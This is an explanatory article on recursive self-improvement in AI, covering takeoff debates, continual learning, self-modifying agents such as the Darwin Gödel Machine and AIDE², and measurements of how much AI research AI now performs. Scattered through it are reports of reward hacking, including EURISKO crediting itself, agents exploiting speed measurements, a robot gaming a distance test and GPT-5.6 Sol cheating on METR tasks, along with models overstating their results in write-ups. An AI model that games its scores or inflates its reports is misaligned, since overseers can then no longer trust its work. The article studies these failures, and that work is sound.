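Inputs other than chips could also run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers human labour, the compute that runs AI researchers, the compute that trains new models, and data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that data could be a bottleneck.

Human labour matters for as long as AI can do only part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most that a research team could achieve if it had unlimited AI labour for the tasks AI can do:

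ceiling = human labour ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, is below 1. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks. If every task is indispensable and σ is 0, the ceiling is ten times what people could do alone. With σ at 0.5, it is 100 times. If AI can do only half the tasks, the ceilings fall to 2 and 4 times.

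Partial automation may therefore speed up research much less than people expect until AI can do nearly all of the work. Research then no longer has to wait for humans, but the shortage of chips still limits it.

### Intelligence depends on its surroundings

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of what makes people intelligent. A clever person raised alone in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", because most human ability comes from language, books, tools and other people. He also noted that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Since it takes a whole civilisation to build an AI, he saw no reason why a single AI should be able to build a better one by itself.

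Chollet added that civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for centuries without an intelligence explosion. Scientists use their instruments to build better ones, but they also have to specialise more and train for longer. He judged that science had progressed at a roughly steady rate despite much greater effort.

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson expected AI to improve through many small innovations from across the economy, which firms would trade and copy, so no single project would get far ahead of the others. He disputed where growth would happen more than how fast it would be.

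Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He argued that we can learn little from differences among people about what a much better mind could do, because Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than anyone else's. He thought it was better to compare humans with chimpanzees, since chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings but have never built a rocket. His other main example was AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

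AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without accumulated culture. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games quickly and know who won each one. AI research resembles Go when a program can check the result in seconds, but much less so when the result depends on training a large model for months. Where gaining experience takes a lot of compute, Chollet's argument becomes another version of the compute argument. His jungle example also fits current AI poorly, since developers train models on a large part of human culture before the models do any research.

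Chollet called self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" in AI Podcast's interview clip *François Chollet*, but said that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He also thinks AGI is possible, and Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) is about his own attempt to build it.

### Adoption takes time

Even if AI improved very quickly, the rest of the world might change slowly. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the essay places AI in the tradition of electricity, the car and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's progress into better models, useful products, early adoption, and adaptation, in which organisations and laws change to suit the technology.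 They expect adaptation to take decades.

Their favourite precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged their factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan applied the argument to self-improvement in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology). He estimated that software engineers spent only about a third of their work writing and debugging code. The rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the finished product. If AI made coding instantaneous, a twelve-week project would still take about eight weeks. A new medicine may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however quickly an AI proposes it.

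His position on self-improvement seems to have softened. In an earlier statement quoted by O'Reilly, he said that he and Kapoor did not expect its arrival to be "an exception to these patterns". In July 2026 he said their framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, and he called self-improvement "achievable in the lab". He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But he thought near-term self-improvement might greatly increase AI's speed and efficiency, because computers can check those results. This is a significant concession, since efficiency drives the software loop.

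AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that self-improvement will produce models capable enough to overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. That may be true of badly designed software or missing expertise, but it is less convincing for clinical trials, where researchers must wait to see how patients fare.

A better reply is that the software loop doesn't depend on the public adopting anything. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the improvement of models from their effects on society, and slow adoption mainly limits the effects. Some effects could also come quickly, since someone who steals a model that is good at hacking could use it without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise. The adoption argument is therefore a good reason to expect jobs and economic growth to change gradually, but it does little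 to show that the danger is small.

### Gradual takeoff can still be fast

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would probably be continuous. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. Companies will use it, so the next system will arrive in a world that has already changed. Christiano still expected an intelligence explosion. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project would suddenly leap ahead of a world that still looked normal.

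Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve faster growth than China had at its peak. His warning in November 2026 of a high risk of AI takeover within three years is consistent with this view.

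Mathematically, growth can also be both smooth and extremely fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Forethought paper, examines how long each round of improvement takes. If every new model takes at least three months to build, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each model improves on the last. But if four successive models brought gains of 2, 4, 8 and 16 times, capability would still rise 1,024-fold in a year.

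A continuous takeoff would give people some warning, because weaker systems would cause visible problems before stronger ones arrived, but people might not have long to act on it. A government that took three years to pass a law in response would finish with only a year left, at most, in Christiano's four-year doubling of world output.

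## Whether today's systems can learn on their own

Researchers have already built many small-scale versions of the self-improving AI systems that the takeoff debate is about. Their experiments show what a single system can do without a company's people, chips and other AI agents.

A rising score shows that a system has improved, but testing whether it has become better at improving takes a separate experiment. Suppose a coding assistant has rewritten itself ten times. Researchers could make two copies of some program, have the original assistant improve one and the rewritten assistant improve the other on the same budget, and compare the two programs on new tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this a swap test. Both assistants have to start from the same program because gains within a single run depend partly on how much room for improvement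 is left. Those gains can shrink even while the assistant is getting better at improving programs, or grow when it isn't.

### Why released models don't learn

Developers keep a released model's weights fixed partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model learned earlier. A neural network uses the same weights for many purposes, so training it on one company's contracts can also make it worse at French.

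*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that training does more damage the further it moves a model's weights. In its experiments, models learned facts one after another in the same weights. They were better at using a fact to answer new questions after training on varied examples of it than after training on the same wording repeatedly. Later training often made them stop giving the right answer, but sometimes that answer remained more probable than it had been before they learned the fact, so some "forgotten" facts were partly retained.

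Two results from October 2026 show how developers might reduce forgetting. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), researchers froze different parts of a network during training to find out where forgetting happens. Most of it happened in the numbers that a model uses to score possible next words, specifically those for words that rarely appear in the new text. Each training step treats an absent word as a wrong guess and lowers its score slightly, and a standard training algorithm then magnifies these changes. A one-line correction to the algorithm removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting without making the models worse at learning the new material. Repairing the scores after training instead recovered less than 5 per cent.

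The other result concerns weight matrices, the grids of numbers that connect a network's layers. A matrix acts strongly on some patterns in its input, called directions, and weakly on others. Training on example answers mostly changes how the matrix acts on the strong directions, while reinforcement learning mostly doesn't and causes less forgetting. "Subspace Tuning", the method in *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), allows changes only in the weak directions. Models still learned new tasks well with as much as 99 per cent of the directions protected, and in large models forgetting nearly disappeared.

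The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) found that the most reliable remedy was to mix old training data with the new, but people who adapt someone else's model often don't have the old data. The newer methods matter because they work without it. They still aren't self-learning, because engineers choose the new material and start the training. A model that learned on its own would have to pick out the useful lessons from a week of ordinary work that included mistakes.

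### Learning without changing the weights

Long inputs, written notes and searchable records avoid forgetting because they do not change the model's weights. *DYNA* (2026), for example, stores new facts in a network of linked entries outside the model.

Notes can also improve performance on harder tasks. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI, describes Reflexion, a 2023 system that wrote notes on each failure and reread them before trying a similar task. It solved 91 per cent of problems in a programming test, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4, the previous best. But the underlying model was no better than before without the notes.

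*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that no method it tested suited every kind of change. It turned standard tests into sequences in which new subjects arrived, facts went out of date and earlier events mattered later. It then compared prompts that improve with experience, compressed records of past text, training on examples and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning during use worked best when facts changed, although it easily went wrong when rewards were unreliable. A system that learned on its own would therefore also need to judge which lessons to write down and which to train into its weights.

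Current systems can keep new knowledge, and in 2026 researchers made progress in training it into the weights. Self-improving systems also have a way to select which changes to keep.

### A proof or a score

In *Goedel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the most demanding rule for accepting changes. His hypothetical program could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the change would serve its goal better than leaving the code alone. Nobody has made this practical, because useful changes can rarely be proved useful in advance. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding assistant on one project and hinder it on another, and the only way to find out is to try it.

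Douglas Lenat's EURISKO program already used trial and error in 1981. It worked with rules of thumb and could write and rate new ones, including rules for producing other rules. Lenat entered it in a national tournament for a space-battle game. It designed fleets, simulated battles and revised its strategy after defeats. It won in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the game's rules.

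EURISKO also produced an early case of what researchers now call reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. According to Huxiu, one rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something. The rule that added its name was rated almost as useful as possible, although it had discovered nothing important. EURISKO had changed its rules for making rules, but Lenat's tournament victories didn't test whether the later rules were better at producing improvements.

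### Models that make their own training material

Each version of AlphaZero, the board-game program, played the games that trained the next one. This improved its play, but it had no way to get better at designing training procedures.

Language models can use a similar loop when someone can check their answers. In STaR, from 2022, a model works through problems, keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers and trains on it. When it gets a problem wrong, it is given the correct answer and tries to generate reasoning that leads to it. People still supply the problems and the answers.

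SEAL, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2025, has a model write its own training text. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. It trains on this text, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL then trains the model on the self-edits that led to better answers, to teach it to write more useful ones.

Training on the passage alone gave 33.5 per cent correct answers. Adding text the model wrote itself, called self-edits, raised this to 39.7 per cent before the model had practised writing them, and to 47 per cent after two rounds of practice. This comes close to showing that the model got better at improving itself, because the later self-edits were more useful as training material. But the model that trained on them had changed too, so the two scores didn't start from the same model. SEAL's answers about earlier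 passages also got worse when it learned new ones.

In Absolute Zero, also from 2025, a single model invents short programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or working out which input produced it, and then tries to solve them. A computer runs the code to check the answers. The model earns one reward for solving puzzles and another for inventing puzzles that it can solve only some of the time, since it learns little from those that are trivial or impossible. A model with 7 billion weights gained about ten points on average across coding and mathematics tests, without training on any problems written by people. The designers chose the types of puzzle, both rewards and the final tests. They didn't test whether a fresh copy of the original model would learn more from the later puzzle-setter's puzzles than from the first one's.

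### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of self-rewriting code but replaces the proof with a test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a project of the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Japanese company Sakana AI, started with a simple coding agent built around a model with fixed weights. The agent could rewrite its scaffold in a repeated cycle:

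1. A selection rule picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies records of its performance on coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and then more if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

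The archive prevents one bad change from ruining the run, because the system can return to any earlier version. It also lets a weak version lead to a better one, which happened twice on the way to the best agent.

Over 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agent learned to edit parts of files instead of replacing them whole, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The improvement was not specific to one model. When the researchers switched to a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent.

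The size of the gain on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, depends on which tasks researchers report. On the 50 tasks that guided the run, the score rose by 24 points, from 14 to 38 per cent. On the full test, which consists mostly of tasks the system hadn't used, it rose by 16.5 points, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Later systems of this type scored much higher, including 78.3 per cent on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench reported in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), but they used newer models.

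The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made every change. That version's progress slowed after early gains, while the full system kept improving, which suggests that updating the improver helped. But the two runs soon had different programs to improve, so this wasn't a swap test.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* treats better coding scores as proof that the system had "gotten better at improving itself", on the grounds that rewriting an agent is a coding task. But Liu and colleagues point to later work in which an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants were, so coding and self-improvement need separate tests.

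### AIDE² and its eight-day run

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI for improving a research agent. The system has two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent tries to improve pieces of code, such as a program that trains a small model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. AIDE² then grades the rewritten agent by its results on data that the agent can't see, and keeps the rewrite if the grade is the highest so far.

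During eight days without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version switched between several research strategies to avoid getting stuck on one idea. It also read short summaries instead of its full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the tests.

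Seven successive improvements sound like strong evidence, but a loop can accept changes through luck. Suppose that none of the 99 rewrites is any better than the original and the scores differ only by chance. The first rewrite has a one-in-two chance of beating the original's score, the second has a one-in-three chance of setting a new record, and so on:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Chen, Zhu and Zheng use this calculation to show how many "improvements" a useless loop would accept on average. One run of AIDE² accepted seven, only slightly more than that average of 4.2, and two further runs accepted only two and four.

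The better evidence comes from four outside tests that were not used to choose the rewrites. The final agent beat the original on all four and matched or beat the engineers' agent. One test, on weather forecasting, was unlike anything in the run. The agents also became less prone to reward hacking. On separate tasks that involved speeding up small pieces of code for later use in a larger program, the original exploited the speed measurement in 55 per cent of cases, the engineers' agent in 39 per cent and the final agent in 32 per cent.

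However, the eight-day run wasn't recursive in the strict sense. The engineers' agent proposed the rewrites throughout, and the improved research agents never took over that job.

### Why the scorer matters

| System | What it could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theory only) | Any of its code | Its initial goal and the assumptions behind its proofs |
| EURISKO | Its rules, including those that made rules | The game and the system for rating rules |
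| AlphaZero | Its weights | The games, the reward and the training procedure |
| SEAL | Its training text and weights | The passages, questions and reward |
| Absolute Zero | Its problems and weights | The types of problem, the rewards and the final tests |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | The model, the coding tests and the selection rule |
| AIDE² | The research agent's scaffold | The models, tasks, budgets, private grading and outer agent |

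In each case, people decided what counted as an improvement. If their measure has a flaw, a system that searches for higher scores is likely to exploit it, because that can be easier than improving at the task.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robot whose system accepted a new skill only after the skill had passed several tests. The robot never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds. One test counted the robot as having reached an object if it came within a certain distance, and the system learned to stop exactly at that distance. In another experiment, a model judged its own answers, and the share it approved rose from 72 to 94 per cent while the share that were correct stayed at 20 per cent. Judges built on other companies' models accepted many of the same mistakes, so a second AI judge is not always an independent check.

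AIDE² reduces this problem by giving the research agent one score to improve and using a second score, measured on hidden data, to choose which agents to keep. But a hidden test can only measure what its designers thought to test. Sakana AI reports that its experiments have produced "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment".

The need for a reliable score also limits which subjects self-improving systems can work in. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counted 55 improvement loops across 22 fields. In 53 of those loops, the system could check its work by running a test, comparing it with a known answer, using a simulation or reproducing a published result. Models contain a good deal of knowledge about law, history and clinical decisions, but practical work in these fields rarely has an answer that a computer can check. According to Der Spiegel (2026), the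 loop may stop after its first round if the system has no way to determine whether its last change was good.

A system also stops improving once it has learned everything that a fixed test can detect, according to University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). The Cambridge team's solution is to improve the evaluators alongside the agents. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the system compares new evaluators with a fixed set of correct judgements to stop the standards from drifting, so it still depends on an outside standard. The share of AI-written papers that a panel of AI reviewers accepted rose from 21.8 to 40.5 per cent, but the panels included evaluators that the system had developed itself. In a similar experiment with mathematical proofs, the evolved system scored no better than one designed by people (4.03 against 4.08) once the researchers removed its own grader.

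### Systems that became better improvers

Few researchers have run the swap test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies whose authors described their systems as recursively self-improving. Twenty-six claimed that the improver itself had improved, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. Only 20 of the 90 repeated the whole process and checked the results of each run.

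The four swap tests gave mostly positive results. In STOP, the oldest system, a language model improved a short program designed to improve other programs. The rewritten program worked better than the original with GPT-4, but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Sivia, a 2026 system that revises written skills, did better with the revision method it learned than with its original one.

MetaRSI, a system by Tan and colleagues, can change its training data, scaffold and weights, and can also revise how it proposes these changes. They compared the original improver with the updated one by having each work on a separate copy of the same system. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, almost 50% more.

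The fourth system, MASS, changed the weights of the model that did the improving. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Sakana AI and UC Berkeley, describes a model that wrote plans for dividing a research task among copies of itself, carried them out and judged the results. The model then trained on records of its best work and began again. Over two rounds, its win rate against the original model rose from 53.9 to 69.9 per cent on three test tasks. After one round, it was also better than the original at improving plans for the same tasks.

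Other AI models judged these contests, and one of them had also written the tasks. MASS showed no clear gain on two programming benchmarks with automatically checked answers. This weakens the evidence that the model became more capable in general, although it may have become better at organising open-ended research.

Another 2026 result passes the test even more clearly. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the system could rewrite the part that proposes changes. The model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. The system practised reviewing papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot. The researchers then moved it to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

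Chen, Zhu and Zheng didn't count an earlier transfer experiment from this project, because the improver had moved to the new job together with the agent it had been improving. The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026 tests the improver separately from that agent. Each improver started with the same simple grading agent and had 50 attempts. The original improver typically produced no gain, while the evolved one raised the score from 0 to 0.62. During its earlier practice, the evolved improver had built tools for tracking results and remembering what had worked. Improvers from the original Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain on the new job, even with instructions adapted to the practice tasks.

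The gain was this large partly because the simple agent started at zero. It didn't give its answers in the required format, so an improver that fixed this could make rapid progress. It is also unclear whether the advantage lasted. When the system could keep revising its improver for 200 rounds, it reached 0.64 with the earlier practice and 0.61 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

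AIDE² has been tested this way too, but the result was inconclusive. Srikanth and colleagues had one of the improved research agents propose rewrites and compared it with the engineers' agent, starting from the same code. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers'. The improved agent seemed to reach that level in about half as many steps, but three runs were too few to be sure, and the researchers considered a decisive experiment too expensive. The engineers' agent was also a strong human-designed improver, and so a harder standard than the system's own first version.

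A system can therefore become better at improving, at least for one step and on tasks with a usable score. For a process to be self-accelerating, however, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires each new version, over several generations, to make a comparable improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same resources. Most current systems seem to follow the opposite pattern. In *CoEvoBench* (2026), which tested how well language models improve AI agents, the first new version typically accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain, and later rounds added little.

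A developer might get as much from letting an agent work longer as from having it redesign itself. *Dalek* (2026) cites an experiment in which systems that rewrote their scaffolds did not consistently beat an unchanged system that used the same computing budget for more attempts or longer reasoning.

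## How much of AI research AI systems now do

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² improved programs that people had chosen, using scores that people had set up. Research at an AI company also requires deciding what to study, and often there is no known answer to check the results against. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of this work their models do, and some are very high. Outside researchers got much weaker results when they gave similar models open research questions.

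Suppose a researcher suspects that a model learns little from web pages it has already seen. A project to investigate this would go through six stages, and AI's share of the work differs greatly between them.

| Stage | In this project | Who mostly does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Ask whether repeated pages hold the model back | People |
| Designing an experiment | Plan to train two small models, one on data without repeats | AI if the goal is precise, otherwise people |
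| Writing the code | Write a program that finds and removes the repeats | AI |
| Running it | Start both training runs and fix whatever crashes | AI, with people stepping in on longer jobs |
| Judging the result | Decide whether a 1 per cent difference is real | People, with help from AI |
| Deciding what comes next | Try the idea on a large model or drop it | People |

The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* broadly expected this order. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and that coding would be automated first.

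### Writing the code

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The share was a few per cent before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding assistant, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

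Anthropic also reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. The detailed version compares the code a typical engineer merged per day in the second quarter of 2026 with the amount in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

The quality of Claude's code seems to have improved too. Many of the company's staff think it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent. Another copy of Claude graded the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude clearly finished the task without needing correction. An engineer who overlooks a mistake won't correct it,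 so this measure could miss some failures.

Some of the new code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have given anyone the job, so the estimate doesn't measure time saved.

People still have to review the code, and at Anthropic this has become a bottleneck. Claude now also checks every proposed change there. The company ran this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. That is impressive because very good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed roughly two-thirds of them.

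OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how long the company's agents run. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than people did. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures show how much researchers rely on agents, but an agent can run for eight hours without making progress. Over the previous six months, even among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to intervene at least once in more than half.

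### Running experiments

Anthropic's speed test for each new Claude model is a small version of this stage. The model rewrites training code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training would become 52 times faster. The comparison with people is more informative, and it shows that Claude has become much better than a skilled researcher at this task.

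Claude is also good at diagnosing failures. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure one causing the crashes and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. A person would normally need two or three days.

At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company's computing power has grown a lot since 2025, which probably accounts for part of the increase. A less direct sign is that researchers ask for less help. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Unlike the amount of code, attendance doesn't change just because agents produce more text.

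OpenAI also has an internal index of self-improvement, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 41.7. According to The Decoder, the index covers debugging research systems, making low-level code and training recipes more efficient, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. These tasks fall mostly in the middle stages of the table, and OpenAI selected the problems, so the score doesn't measure the share of AI research that Sol can do. The Decoder also reports that Sol carried out the post-training of Luna, a smaller model, from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) nevertheless placed both Sol and Luna below the lower of the company's two thresholds for self-improvement.

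Outsiders have found it hard to estimate how long a task such models can handle. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. The range was so wide because Sol had cheated on several of the long tasks and METR discarded those attempts. METR doesn't regard the number as a robust measurement, and it judged from other evidence that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills relevant to AI research had become harder to measure even as they improved.

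AI also seems to perform much worse on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI to examine the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model expected from its benchmark scores to handle 33-hour tasks would reliably complete only one-hour tasks in actual research work. Differences in how people time tasks and define success may explain part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to account for a factor of 33.

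### Designing experiments and finding methods

Anthropic's best evidence that Claude can design experiments comes from a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 per cent, a method that raised the strong model to 70 per cent would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents that proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings closed 97 per cent.

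The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had about ten times as long, so the contest wasn't equal. But $18,000 is cheap for a result like this, and the agents designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and the scoring. The result didn't transfer cleanly to the larger models in Anthropic's products, perhaps because the agents had fitted their method too closely to the small ones.

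In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI gave models the harder task of inventing a training method. It compared their results with those of a recent human method that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. If the human method cut training costs by 20 per cent, for example, the models' methods would cut them by 3 per cent and 0.4 per cent. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

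Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. The experiment was meant to test whether models would find the human method themselves, but both of these models already knew of it. Their results are therefore evidence only of how well they can use a known idea.

The models seem to have fallen short because they lacked a good enough idea. The target was probably clear enough, since Epoch could measure the gain to within a few per cent of the human one. Anthropic's agents may have had an easier search, in which many small variations on known techniques could add up to a high score. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and problems.

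AI's successes at optimisation are similar. One AI system rewrote a calculation used in AlphaFold and beat the best human versions by more than 15 per cent. The specialists who set the problem noted that it used much the same strategy as the best human programmers but executed it better. People, meanwhile, invented Muon, a new training algorithm that in October 2024 cut the record time in a public contest to train a small language model from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

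### Open questions without a score

Most tests of how well AI systems do research avoid open questions, because someone would have to judge the answers. Peer reviewers could do this, but they are overworked and inconsistent. An AI-written paper has passed the first round of review at a machine-learning workshop, but that workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents got each paper's question, six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The answers weren't in the models' training data, and the graders were well placed to judge the work because they had already spent months on the same question.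 Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation".

The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors rejected both results.

Agents tend to fail on long research projects because they give up on promising lines too early, or trust a weak hypothesis too much and spend the rest of the budget on it. They also manage time badly, struggle to coordinate parallel experiments, and run out of space in their context windows. The context window is a technical limit, but most of the other problems are failures of judgement that better coding wouldn't fix. Agents occasionally beat a strong published result, so they have some ability to do this work, but they can't do it reliably.

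The study used only two questions, and the graders may have preferred answers that resembled their own. NeurIPS rejects most of the papers that people submit, so a rejection doesn't show that an agent is worse than a typical researcher. Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton researchers who expect AI's effects to be gradual, co-wrote the study, though they didn't grade the work. The study is still valuable because it shows the same agents, on the same projects, succeeding at the engineering and failing at the research.

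Newer models haven't clearly closed the gap. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to the summary in its *Our latest work*.

### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic has tested how well Claude makes the small decisions in research about what to try next. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude on an open-ended problem, then gave various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time. In April 2026, it preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion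 64 per cent of the time.

The researcher had made a mistake at every one of those moments, so the result doesn't show that Claude has overtaken Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also tried 127 moments at which the researcher had made a good choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If we take the 64 and 20 per cent figures at face value, a model would give the better suggestion more than half the time only if over two-thirds of a researcher's decisions were mistakes. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still a sign of progress. A model like this could already be useful as a second opinion, provided the researcher can recognise when it is right.

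There is less evidence about how far AI systems choose what to study. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. OpenAI used these categories to sort the text that its researchers' agents produce. The amount of text in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. That fraction probably understates AI's influence on planning, because a decision to drop a project can be written in a few words, while a training program takes thousands. However, OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

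The pattern also holds outside AI companies. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from its general user base and found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

### How much the missing judgement matters

The companies' figures and the outside tests are therefore compatible. When someone at Anthropic gives Claude a task, a person has already decided that the task is worth doing and will later decide whether the result is good. Kirgis and colleagues left both decisions to the agents, so an agent that writes nearly all of a company's code could easily fail their test.

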